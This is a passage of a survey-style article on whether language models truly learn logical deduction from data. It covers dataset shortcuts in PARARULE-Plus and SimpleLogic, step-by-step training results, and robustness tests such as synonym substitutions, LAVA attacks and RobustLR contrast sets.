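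This also casts doubt on the training gains. Because RuleTaker's statements without a proof are mostly at shallow depths, answering "false" to every statement containing "not" would work well on its deepest questions and badly on its shallow ones. If RoBERTa had carried over even part of this shortcut, its accuracy should have risen on deep questions and fallen on shallow ones, as it did for the model trained to depth 2. Training on longer proofs could have produced the same gains, and the score of 66.1% at depth 5 shows that the model didn't use the shortcut consistently. But the gains can't be taken as evidence of better deduction until somebody repeats the experiment with balanced questions.

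Lin and colleagues rewrote some of the rules behind the data so that the answers would not depend on the form of the question, and added four more rules. They then repeated the experiment with 500,000 training questions at depth 2. They report that training on every word consistently did better than training on the answer alone across their reasoning tasks, which included PARARULE-Plus. The original version could not have shown a difference because both methods had perfect scores on it.

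It is harder to tell how well the repair worked. The one printed example asks about "The bear is not heavy", and the answer is "false", so it still follows the old pattern. Its proof takes three steps instead of two, and its 15 rules match the original depth-3 skeleton one by one. The example probably comes from the unrepaired data.

The fault could affect other people's results too. Several other collections, including OpenAI's Evals, have incorporated PARARULE-Plus, according to *PARARULE-Plus-Depth-5*, qbao775's page hosting part of the dataset.

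### Training on the question alone

Training a model on only the statements and their labels, with the theory deleted from every training and test problem, is a simple check that would have caught this before release. Without the facts and rules, the model has nothing to deduce from, so it should do no better than always giving the most common answer, but on PARARULE-Plus it would score 100%. Richardson and colleagues had already run this kind of check on their own logic problems in 2019.

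The check needs to be run separately at each depth, because opposite regularities can cancel out in the total. On ParaRules, answering "false" to every question containing "not" and "true" to everything else would score about 50% over the whole test. By the counts reconstructed earlier, however, it would score about 33% at depth 0 and 93% at depth 3. PARARULE-Plus thus has an extreme form of an imbalance already present in the deep questions of the older datasets.

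Fixing the imbalance means adding statements without a proof, both with and without "not", until "not" no longer predicts the answer at any depth. In PARARULE-Plus, this could expose another shortcut. Anne's properties all come from the group of words about being small, so "Anne is little" is likely to be provable and "Anne is wealthy" is not. A model could exploit this by comparing the statement with the facts, and a check that uses only the question can't detect that. Deleting only the rules would test for it, since a model that still scores well without the rules cannot be applying them.

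A dataset could pass both checks and still contain shortcuts. Some regularities, like those researchers found in SimpleLogic, involve the whole theory and appear only when the rules are present.

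## SimpleLogic: near-perfect scores without the reasoning procedure

A model can answer PARARULE-Plus questions from the word "not" because of how the dataset's makers chose them, and a better choice would have prevented this. Honghua Zhang and colleagues argued in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that other shortcuts are much harder to avoid because they follow from logic itself. To show this, they trained BERT on SimpleLogic, a very plain set of problems they had built. BERT scored almost perfectly, but they concluded that it had not learned to reason.

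### One person and one wording

Every SimpleLogic problem is about one person, Alice. Each fact gives her an adjective, as in "Alice tender". Each rule is a definite clause, with one to three adjectives as its conditions and one as its conclusion, as in "If lonely and hypocritical, then perfect". The question is whether another adjective applies to Alice under the closed-world assumption.

SimpleLogic has no negation and no relations between individuals, and all its rules follow the same template. A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It has at least one fact, and it has at most four rules per adjective, so a problem can have up to 120 rules. Proof depth ranges from 0 to 6.

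One published problem has 66 rules and three facts: Alice is shiny, tender and lonely. The question is whether Alice is dull. Lonely people are tame, tame people are friendly, and friendly people are dull, so the answer is "true" at depth 3. The hard part is finding these three rules among the 66.

### A BERT that solves every problem

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT model with *n* layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs up to *n* − 2 steps. They chose the model's parameters by hand so that it carries out forward chaining. The proof rules out the model's size or structure as the reason for failures on these problems.

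In each layer of BERT, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text collect information from other positions. A small network then processes each position separately. The hand-built version works as follows:

1. The first layer turns each rule into a block with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Each slot holds a vector that identifies an adjective and a number for whether that adjective is proved (1) or not (0). If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that always count as true fill the empty slots. A fact becomes a rule with nothing but dummies as its conditions.
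2. In each later layer, every condition uses attention to look for conclusions with the same adjective, and copies their truth value. The copy is slightly imprecise. It lies between 0.8 and 1 if some block has already proved the adjective, and between 0 and 0.2 if none has.
3. The small network adds up the three copied values. If their sum is *s*, the conclusion's new truth value is 10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)].

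Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, so the formula gives exactly 1. If even one condition is unproved, the sum is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the formula gives 0. Each layer therefore performs one round of forward chaining, and the last layer reads off the answer.

The standard small BERT has 12 layers, so it can carry out ten reasoning steps, four more than SimpleLogic requires. Zhang and colleagues programmed this version and report that it solved every problem up to depth 10. Some set of parameters therefore solves SimpleLogic perfectly, but this doesn't show whether training finds it.

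### Two ways to sample the same problems

Sampling uniformly from all SimpleLogic problems would be useless for training, because over 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods, rule-priority and label-priority. Both can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but not with the same probability.

Rule-priority sampling draws the facts and rules first and then works out which adjectives they prove. Label-priority sampling decides first which adjectives will be true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both can arrive at the same tiny problem, here with letters for adjectives:

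| | Rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Draw the facts B and C and the rules A ∧ B → D, B → E and B ∧ C → F | Decide that B, C, E and F are true and that A and D are false |
| Finish | Forward chaining proves E and F, so B, C, E and F are true and A and D are false | Make B and C facts, then draw rules that fit, such as A ∧ B → D, B → E and B ∧ C → F |

The label-priority sampler could not have drawn the rule B → D, because B is true and D is supposed to be false. It also arranges the adjectives in layers and gives every false adjective above the bottom layer at least one rule whose conditions are all false. Rule-priority problems have no such guarantee, so the two kinds of problem differ in ways a model could detect.

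Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, 80,000 at each depth. They trained one BERT model on each set and tested both models on both kinds of problem. They also trained a third model on a mixture and tested it on label-priority problems from a slightly altered sampler, which tends to give true statements more alternative proofs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

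| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
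| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Forward chaining would score 100% in every cell. On rule-priority problems, the label-priority model scored only 66.9% at depth 1 and 53.0% at depth 2. Its accuracy partly recovered at greater depths, which is odd because longer proofs should be harder. The model was probably relying on something that happens to match the right answer more often in deep rule-priority problems.

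A model trained on both kinds of problem did well on both, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.6% to 55.2% when the sampler changed again. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that training on more samplers would eventually produce a model that reasons correctly everywhere.

These results show that BERT had not learned a procedure valid for every theory, although RuleTaker's 99% might have suggested it had. What it learned instead is less clear. The rule-priority model still scored 99.3% on label-priority problems at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, so whatever it used for short proofs carried over well. Saying that BERT "has not learned to reason" is fair if reasoning means getting every problem right, but it hides the difference between this model and the label-priority one, which failed almost immediately.

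Accuracy collapsed in this experiment even though the wording never changed, so when a model does badly on paraphrased text, some of the loss may come from the underlying theories. ParaRules, for example, recombines facts and rules from different theories, which amounts to using a new sampler. However, changing the sampler in SimpleLogic barely affected questions at depth 0, where the lowest score was 97.3%. The RuleTaker models failed to recognise many of the stated facts in ParaRules, and a new sampler is unlikely to explain that part of their failure.

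### Why more rules mean more true answers

In a theory without negation, adding a rule can create new proofs but never invalidates existing ones, so theories with more rules tend to prove more. Among the rule-priority problems, 49.9% of the answers are "true" for those with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% for those with 80.

The problem about whether Alice is dull shows how strong the effect can be. Its theory mentions 27 adjectives, and forward chaining from three facts proves all of them except "plain", "ugly", "glamorous" and "sincere". Someone who answered "true" only because the theory was long would be right on 23 of the 27 possible questions.

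More facts also make a "true" answer likelier, and more conditions per rule make it less likely, because every condition is another thing to prove. Zhang and colleagues measure the number of conditions with what they call the branching factor:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A rule's length is the number of adjectives in it, apparently including the conclusion. The problem above has two facts and three rules, of lengths 3, 2 and 3, so its branching factor is (2 + 8) / (2 + 3) = 2. In rule-priority data, the share of true answers falls as the branching factor rises.

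None of these regularities is a design mistake. The number of rules also predicts the answer in label-priority problems and under uniform sampling, though the relationship differs. A model that learns the relationship for one sampler will therefore misjudge problems from another, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the failures in the table.

### What balancing the data achieved

To test this explanation, they built a version of the rule-priority data in which the number of rules no longer predicts the answer, because half the answers are true and half are false at every rule count up to 80. They generated ten times as many problems as they needed and kept a selection with the original spread of rule counts. Deleting surplus true examples instead would have left too few problems with many rules. Only 339 of the 2,322 examples with 80 rules would have remained, compared with 6,822 of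 the 6,860 with 38 rules.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule-priority | Original rule-priority | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Original rule-priority | Balanced | 96.7 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| Original rule-priority | Label-priority | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | Original rule-priority | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 97.8 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
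| Balanced | Label-priority | 93.1 | 81.3 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points at depth 6 when the number of rules no longer helped predict the answer. The model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points on the same change of test, so the balanced problems seem to be somewhat harder. Zhang and colleagues' claim that only the use of the rule count can explain the original model's drop is therefore slightly too strong. The remaining 4.6 points are still good evidence that the original model was using the rule count or something closely related.

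Removing this one shortcut raised accuracy on label-priority problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. The model still got almost a third of these problems wrong, so the rule count explained only part of its errors.

Removing several shortcuts together quickly increases the amount of raw data needed. If a share *p* of the problems with a given feature are true, the share that are false is 1 − *p*, and a balanced set of the same size needs at least 0.5 / (1 − *p*) times as much raw data. The table shows this calculation for one combination of features.

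| Problems with | Share true | Raw data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, a branching factor of about 2.7 and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are minimums, since other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could list all such features, and that removing them all is computationally infeasible.

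The amount of computation needed depends on the paper's method, though, which generates problems at random and discards most of them. Asking two questions about each theory, one with the answer "true" and one with the answer "false", takes less computation. Both questions then come with the same facts and rules, so the rule count, the fact count and the branching factor can't predict the answer. RuleTaker already does roughly this. Pairing questions doesn't remove features that involve the question itself, such as how many rules conclude the adjective it asks about, and the claim that nobody could list every shortcut still seems right.

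### Models that write out their steps

Zhang and colleagues state that their result "naturally extends to other neural models", but they tested only BERT, which answers in a single pass. Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model doesn't have to fit six rounds of forward chaining into one pass, because it can write down each fact it derives and use it in later steps.

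In the most direct reply, *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained two versions of a small ten-layer transformer on rule-priority problems, then tested them on both rule-priority and label-priority problems. One version learned to give only the answer, and the other learned to write out each step of forward chaining first. The version that wrote out its steps scored 100% on rule-priority problems and 99.9% on label-priority ones. The answer-only version did much worse on both.

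This nearly eliminates the gap that Zhang and colleagues found, although the problems were smaller, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules. György and colleagues also balanced their questions by choosing a provable adjective for half of them, whatever the theory, so the number of rules should not have predicted the answer. The answer-only model still did badly, which suggests that removing such features is not enough by itself.

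However, the successful model was trained on examples that each spelled out forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues had asked a different question, whether a model could discover the procedure from problems and answers. It is less surprising that a model can copy the procedure from demonstrations.

György and colleagues treat 99.9% accuracy as a kind of failure, because a correct procedure makes no mistakes. On their test of 2,048 problems, 99.9% accuracy means about two errors. They argue that ordinary training can't be relied on to remove the last errors, because it rewards good average performance and rare cases hardly affect the average.

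One of their examples is a model that compares two 50-digit binary numbers and must learn whether the rule is "greater than" or "greater than or equal to". The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one in 2⁵⁰ random pairs. By their theorem, for at least one of the two rules, any learner with fewer than 2⁴⁹ random examples (about 560 trillion) has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify it. A model can therefore pass any realistic test on random problems and still have learned the wrong rule.

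György and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the researchers behind SimpleLogic. He set a transformer's parameters so that it solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, but further training on examples of the same problem could destroy even that solution.

### Looking inside a small model

High scores on two samplers don't show what procedure a model uses. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) examined the inside of a model to find its procedure on a simpler task. Each problem gives five rules with one condition each, in random order, such as K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E. The model has to decide whether A → E follows. They trained a two-layer transformer to write the relevant rules in order (A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E) and then the answer. It learned to do this almost perfectly from 3,072 examples and did equally well on new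 ones.

The model is small enough to trace what it does at each point:

- To complete a rule that starts with A, it searches the given rules for one with A on the left and copies the letter on the right.
- To continue the chain after reaching B, it searches for a rule with B on the left.
- To decide the answer, it checks whether the last letter of the question appears as a conclusion in the chain it has written.

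When Maltoni and Ferrara checked this on 4,096 new problems, an average of over 99% of the model's attention in the two search operations went to the correct place. This is much stronger evidence of a real procedure than accuracy alone. However, no rule in these problems has two conditions and each provable statement has only one chain, so the model never has to confirm several facts at once or choose between proofs. Also, only about 20% of the two-layer model's training runs converged within 250 passes through the data, compared with 80% for a larger model.

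Models that had to answer without writing out the reasoning chain behaved much as Zhang and colleagues would have predicted. A six-layer model trained on up to 150,000 examples memorised them and did little better than guessing on new ones. On an earlier version of the data, a model succeeded without writing any steps, but only by counting distinct letters, because unprovable problems contained one more than provable ones.

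### Steps that nobody demonstrated

Both of these successes used worked solutions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies training without them, where a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded only for its final answer. The model trained on 12-link chains, using only problems that took at most four steps. It then solved every test problem, including some that took up to 11 steps, by following the chain one link at a time. This comes closer to what Zhang and colleagues thought was so difficult, since nobody had shown the model which steps to write. But following a chain is much easier than the full SimpleLogic task, and the paper's title includes the condition "only with the right data".

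A model's written reasoning steps can also follow patterns in its training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model learned to transform strings of letters by applying the same operation twice. When asked to apply it only once, the model still wrote two steps and got the answer wrong, because it had learned to reproduce the usual number of steps in its training answers.

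A learned procedure can also depend on the symbols used in training. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained models to write out forward chaining on problems much like the rule-priority problems. The models did well with familiar symbols, but a standard transformer failed when even one symbol was new. It ignored the new symbol or replaced it with a familiar one.

Part of the reason is how a transformer represents symbols. It stores a vector for each one, and Lazić and colleagues show that the vectors of unused symbols move closer together during training. Under one common training method, each step multiplies the distance between two of them by at most 1 − η(λ − r²p). Here η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large parameters, r limits the size of the model's internal vectors, and p is the highest probability the model gives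 to either symbol. Once the model has learned never to write these symbols, p is close to zero and the distance keeps shrinking. Eventually the model can hardly tell them apart.

Keeping the vectors fixed at their random starting values solved most of the problem, and so did resetting them regularly if the training data was varied enough. The models could therefore learn forward chaining that applies to any symbol, but ordinary training did not produce it. Paraphrased text would rarely cause this exact failure, because most unfamiliar English words are made of pieces a language model has seen before.

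### Can a model learn to deduce in a single pass?

None of this helps a model that has to answer immediately, as BERT did. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied the related problem of determining which points in a network are connected. Deduction with one-condition rules is similar because a statement is provable if a path of rules leads to it from a fact.

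At first, their results looked like those for SimpleLogic. A two-layer transformer was almost perfect on random networks of 20 points but failed on nearly every network made of two separate chains of ten points. A network counted as correct only if the model was right about every pair of points. The model had learned that two points with many connections are probably linked to each other.

Ye and colleagues then proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle paths of up to 3^*L* links, or nine links for two layers. The model can't properly solve networks with longer paths, and if the training data has too many of them, training pushes it towards the shortcut. When they trained only on networks within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact method. So a one-pass model can learn a correct procedure from examples, at least for this task.

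This contradicts the most pessimistic reading of SimpleLogic, but it doesn't explain why BERT failed there. The training problems needed at most six steps, and the hand-built BERT can manage ten. One difference is that SimpleLogic rules can have up to three conditions, all of which must hold. Another is that Ye and colleagues' models had to label every pair of points in a network, which provides much more information per example than a single true-or-false answer.

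A further experiment by Maltoni and Ferrara suggests that this second difference matters. They trained a six-layer model to write the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The model has to work out the whole route before it can choose the first branch. It reached 99.9% accuracy, learning the points near the leaf first because they are easier to predict. When the model had to answer only whether the leaf was reachable, its accuracy stayed at about 50% to 60% after they removed a flaw in the data.

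### A large model on similar problems

The clearest evidence that the BERT result doesn't extend to all neural models comes from much larger ones. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy and colleagues (2025) generated 3,600 problems in the style of SimpleLogic, with proofs of up to 11 steps. They also made a version that replaced the adjectives with random strings, such as "a#d}" for "kind". OpenAI's GPT-5 answered every problem in both versions correctly without any examples in the prompt. BERT, trained on 40,000 problems of up to seven steps, scored 71% on the version with adjectives and 61% on the version with strings.

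GPT-5 took about 90 hours for each set of problems, compared with about ten minutes for BERT, as one would expect of a model that works through long chains of reasoning before answering. Its perfect score is hard to reconcile with a shortcut like BERT's, which worked for one sampler and failed for the next. But Roy and colleagues sampled problems in only one way, and they could not inspect GPT-5's internal workings as Maltoni and Ferrara did with their small model.

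Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's 2025 model, was less consistent, scoring 93% with adjectives but only 65% with random strings, although the logic was of the same kind. Some of this drop may be unrelated to deduction. Roy and colleagues retried failed requests up to five times and recorded the answer as "false" if they still failed. Strings full of brackets and symbols are also harder to read and copy correctly than ordinary words.

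## Altered problems: new names, removed sentences, changed logic

Researchers can test what a model relies on by altering one aspect of a problem it solves and checking whether its answer changes exactly when it should. Clark and colleagues did this by deleting single sentences from RuleTaker theories. Later researchers also altered names, adjectives and the logic itself. Some alterations change the correct answer without the tester noticing, which can make a model look much worse than it is.

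### A synonym can break a proof

Robustness tests for language models often replace a word with a synonym and assume that the correct answer stays the same. That assumption is usually safe for a film review but not for a logic problem. In the theory about Nora, one rule implies that Nora is smart, and another is "Smart people are green". If a tester changes the second rule to "Intelligent people are green", no sentence in the theory connects "smart" with "intelligent". "Nora is green" can then no longer be proved, so it is false under the closed-world assumption.

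Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, measured the size of this problem on a RoBERTa model trained on RuleTaker. They used HotFlip and TextFooler, two standard programs that search for synonym replacements that change a model's answer. HotFlip fooled the model on 81% of the problems and TextFooler on 84%, judged by the original labels. Gaskell and colleagues then made the same replacements in the formulas behind the sentences and had a logic solver recompute the labels. The success rates fell to 22% and 10%, because most of the model's supposed mistakes were correct answers to the changed problems.

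Such changes are easy to misjudge by eye, and the paper's own example contains an error of this kind. In the example theory, Mark is smart, John is tall if Mark is smart, and tall people are nice. According to the paper, changing "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent" breaks the proof that John is nice. But the theory also contains the rule "Anyone who is not happy is smart". Nothing proves that Mark is happy, so Mark is still smart by negation as failure, and John is still nice.

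Recomputing the labels also assumes a strict reading, because the solver treats "smart" and "intelligent" as unrelated. Most people who read that Mark is intelligent would apply a rule about Mark being smart. On that looser reading, the original label was right and the model failed to recognise a synonym. The lower success rates therefore measure errors in strict deduction, and neither pair of figures measures how well the model handles paraphrase. Some replacements aren't synonyms on any reading. In an example from *NatLogAttack* (2023), TextFooler changed "Betty lives in Germany" to "Betty dies in Germany" in an attack that should have preserved the answer.

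Anyone who rewords a logic problem therefore has to choose a reading and keep the labels consistent with it. The simplest safeguard is to replace a word everywhere it appears in the problem. ParaRules instead rejected any rewording that dropped a property word. If an edit has a predictable effect on the label, the tester can also correct the label by rule. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, negated one premise per problem (making all men immortal, for example) and reversed the label to match.

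Freer rewording needs a check on the logic itself. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn "either ... or" statements into short narrative paragraphs. A model then had to identify from each paragraph the two individuals involved and whether each half of the statement was positive or negative. The result matched the original for 95.4% of the statements on the first attempt. This check is only as reliable as the model doing it, but it can catch a lost "not", which a keyword search would miss.

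### LAVA: attacks with recomputed labels

Gaskell and colleagues built the solver into an attack program of their own, LAVA (short for "Logically consistent AdVersarial Attacker"). It works in four steps:

1. A neural network reads the problem and assigns a probability to each possible alteration. It can negate the question, delete a sentence, or replace a fact with a rule. The new rule has the old fact as its conclusion and other facts from the theory as its conditions.
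2. A program draws a set of alterations, with at most three deletions and three replacements, and applies them to both the sentences and the underlying formulas.
3. The solver recomputes the label.
4. The target model answers the altered problem. If its answer is wrong by the new label, the attack has succeeded, and the network learns to favour such alterations.

In one published LAVA attack, the theory stated that Dave is big, and the question was whether Dave is not big. LAVA changed the question to "Dave is big". It replaced the fact about Dave with the rule "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big", and deleted the facts that Fiona is round and Charlie is furry. After a few more changes, the only fact left was "Fiona is blue", from which nothing follows. The correct answer was now "false", but the model answered "true".

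The example also shows that the solver is necessary, because replacing a fact with a rule preserves the answer only while the rule's conditions hold, and another alteration may remove those conditions.

LAVA fooled RoBERTa on 28.6% of the test problems, although the model had scored 99.3% on the unaltered versions. The success rate depended strongly on the length of the proof, which here means the number of sentences in it:

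| Proof length | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 30.0 |
| 3 or more | 47.4 |

At proof length 0, the attacks never worked because no sentence in the theory matches the question and LAVA cannot create one. Gaskell and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success with proof length to harder problems being easier to attack. Success may also rise because a longer proof contains more sentences whose deletion breaks it.

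LAVA learns which alterations work, so the 28.6% figure is not an error rate for altered problems in general. Random alterations succeeded 10.4% of the time. When LAVA could make 16 attempts at each problem and keep the best, it succeeded on almost half of the problems.

### What the attacks exploited

Gaskell and colleagues found that the model often erred when the statement it had to judge appeared as a condition of a rule, as "Dave is big" does in "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big". It also tended to keep its answer when LAVA deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof. They suggest that the model searches backwards from the question but stops too early.

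They think the model uses shortcuts but relies on them only a little, because otherwise it would be more brittle. The result for random alterations somewhat supports this, since the model still answered about 90% of those problems correctly. But a good shortcut would also give the right answer after most random changes.

Part of LAVA's success may come from a gap in the training data. Its new rules connect people who have nothing to do with one another, such as Fiona, Charlie and Dave, whereas RuleTaker's generator tends to reuse individuals within a rule. A similar gap may have caused the errors on the Electricity4 circuit problems. LAVA's success rate dropped to 10.9% when Gaskell and colleagues disabled fact replacements and to 10.0% when they disabled deletions, so the attack depended on combining the two. Negating the question had little effect.

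Between 80% and 84% of successful attacks on one model also worked on another. Gaskell and colleagues take this as evidence that many models share weaknesses. However, all their models were versions of RoBERTa trained on the same questions, so any gap in those questions would affect them all.

After further training that included successful attacks, RoBERTa's accuracy on the altered problems rose from 71.4% to 96.9%, and its accuracy on the original test rose slightly. As with ParaRules, the higher score is close to an in-distribution result, because the same attacker produced the new training problems. It doesn't show how well the retrained model would perform against an attacker trained to find its remaining weaknesses.

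### New names and new adjectives

Replacing every occurrence of a word leaves the logic intact, so the labels stay correct. Sanyal and colleagues used such swaps to compare the iterative version of ProofWriter with FaiRR, their own system, which selects a rule and facts before writing each conclusion. They took theories with proofs of up to three steps and made five new versions of each. In one test set, they replaced every person or animal with an unfamiliar one, such as Paul, the dinosaur or the shoplifter. In another, they replaced the adjectives with new ones, such as "maroon", "spherical" and "intelligent". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

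| Test problems | ProofWriter, iterative | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| New subjects | 89.6 | 96.8 |
| New adjectives | 97.8 | 96.7 |
| New subjects and adjectives | 94.8 | 95.4 |

On problems with new subjects, ProofWriter scored 99.9% at depth 0, 79.1% at depth 1, 76.6% at depth 2 and 72.7% at depth 3. Accuracy fell about 21 points from depth 0 to depth 1, but only about six more by depth 3. If the model's main difficulty had been chaining rules, accuracy should have fallen more after depth 1.

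The errors seem to arise when ProofWriter writes down the conclusion. It has to copy an unfamiliar name and sometimes writes a familiar one instead, as in the earlier "Dave" example. The conclusion then no longer matches the question, so even a sound deduction is useless. Lazić and colleagues later saw transformers replace new symbols with familiar ones in much the same way.

Sanyal and colleagues found a similar result when they retrained FaiRR's parts one at a time on problems with new subjects. Retraining the part that writes conclusions raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%, while retraining either of the parts that select sentences changed it by at most half a percentage point.

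Oddly, replacing both subjects and adjectives hurt ProofWriter less than replacing the subjects alone. Sanyal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned false associations involving the subjects. If so, familiar adjectives might prompt it to write the names that appeared with them in training, and unfamiliar adjectives would not. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

New adjectives lowered ProofWriter's score by only two points, so vocabulary is unlikely to explain its score of 62.13% on ParaRules, where the property words stay the same.

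### Small changes to the logic

A model should also change its answer when the logic changes. Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *ROBUSTLR*, built sets of problems to test this under the open-world assumption. In one of their examples, Charlie is tall and the rule is "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall", so "Erin is kind" is true. Their contrast sets make small edits to such a theory, along these lines:

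| Edited rule | Is Erin kind? |
|---|---|
| Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall **and round** | unknown |
| Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall **or round** | true |
| Erin is **not** kind, if Charlie is tall | false |
| Erin is kind, if Charlie is **not** tall | unknown |

The researchers trained RoBERTa and several sizes of T5 on 50,000 problems containing "and", "or" and "not". They scored the models by weighted F1, which combines the results for the three labels and reaches 1 only if every answer is right. On new problems from the same generator, the models scored between 0.92 and 1.00. On the contrast sets, they averaged between 0.46 and 0.61, compared with 0.88 for three graduate students in computer science.

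Sanyal and colleagues conclude that negation is the hardest operation for the models, but their detailed results suggest a different explanation. The next table sorts the types of edit by how often they make the correct answer "unknown".

| Type of edit | Edits with the answer "unknown" | RoBERTa | T5-Large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 0 of 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| "Or" with "not" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
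| "And" | 1 of 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| "Not" | 2 of 3 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| "And" with "not" | 3 of 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The scores fall almost steadily as "unknown" becomes more common, whether or not the edit involves negation. The "or" edits are easy because a model that ignores them still gets the right answer.

A control experiment supports this reading. When the researchers removed every "unknown" question from training and testing, RoBERTa's average on the contrast sets rose from 0.47 to 0.83. Its score on the negation set rose from 0.37, the lowest of any set, to 0.90, the highest. The researchers had run this control for a different purpose, which was to balance true and false statements within each training theory so that features such as the number of rules could not predict the answer. The model still made errors under these conditions.

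So the models' main fault was to keep giving a definite answer after an edit had broken the proof. RoBERTa made this mistake when Clark and colleagues deleted critical sentences and when LAVA deleted distant facts. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) found it in three other small models in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*. These models scored 1.00 on the original problems and 1.00 after a redundant rule was deleted, but only 0.25 to 0.30 after an essential rule was deleted. A problem counted as solved only if the model answered all its questions correctly, which makes the drop steeper. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 0.79 on the originals and 0.82 after an essential rule was deleted, so it didn't share this weakness.

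The three small models scored zero when the researchers added a fact that contradicted the theory. This result is less informative because the researchers treated "false" as the correct answer to every question about an inconsistent theory, a convention the models had not learned.

Negation still causes errors in other kinds of question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated one 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40% of the time. This task differs from judging whether a statement follows, because the model has to come up with an alternative.

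### The same logic in another form

RobustLR also has equivalence sets, which rewrite the rules without changing what follows from them. Two of these sets merge pairs of rules. For example, "If Charlie is tall then Erin is kind" and "If Charlie is round then Erin is kind" become one rule with "tall or round". The third uses contraposition, which turns "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" into "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall".

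Models trained on all three operators mostly coped with merged rules, scoring between 0.76 and 0.98. On contraposition they scored between 0.72 and 0.79, which Sanyal and colleagues describe as a drop of about 20%. (The paper also gives a figure of 0.40 for RoBERTa, but its breakdown by label supports 0.79.)

The real drop was much larger, because each score covers a pair of problems, the original and its rewritten version. A pair with one right and one wrong answer still scores 2/3. If a model solves every original, an average score of *s* means it solved a fraction 3*s* − 2 of the rewritten versions. Where the correct answer was "true" or "false", RoBERTa and T5-Large scored 0.72 to 0.75, so they solved only about 16% to 25% of the contraposed problems.

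Contraposition is a poor test of paraphrasing, however, because it changes the deduction as well as the wording. Proving that Erin is kind from the contraposed rule requires assuming that Erin is not kind and deriving that Charlie is not tall, which contradicts the facts. Forward chaining cannot do this, so it would return "unknown". This set was also the hardest for people, who scored 0.81.

Recent models handle contraposition much better. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short questions with four variants of each and checked the labels by hand. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the contraposed version correctly in 72.4% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 93.8%, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, in 98.6%. On the same measure, all the models scored between 94% and 99.7% when the questions were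 reworded in the passive voice, which does not change the logic.

More convoluted rewriting still caused large drops in accuracy in 2025 models. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from FOLIO, a collection of human-written logic problems. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 56%, although two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on the benchmark's original and rewritten questions.

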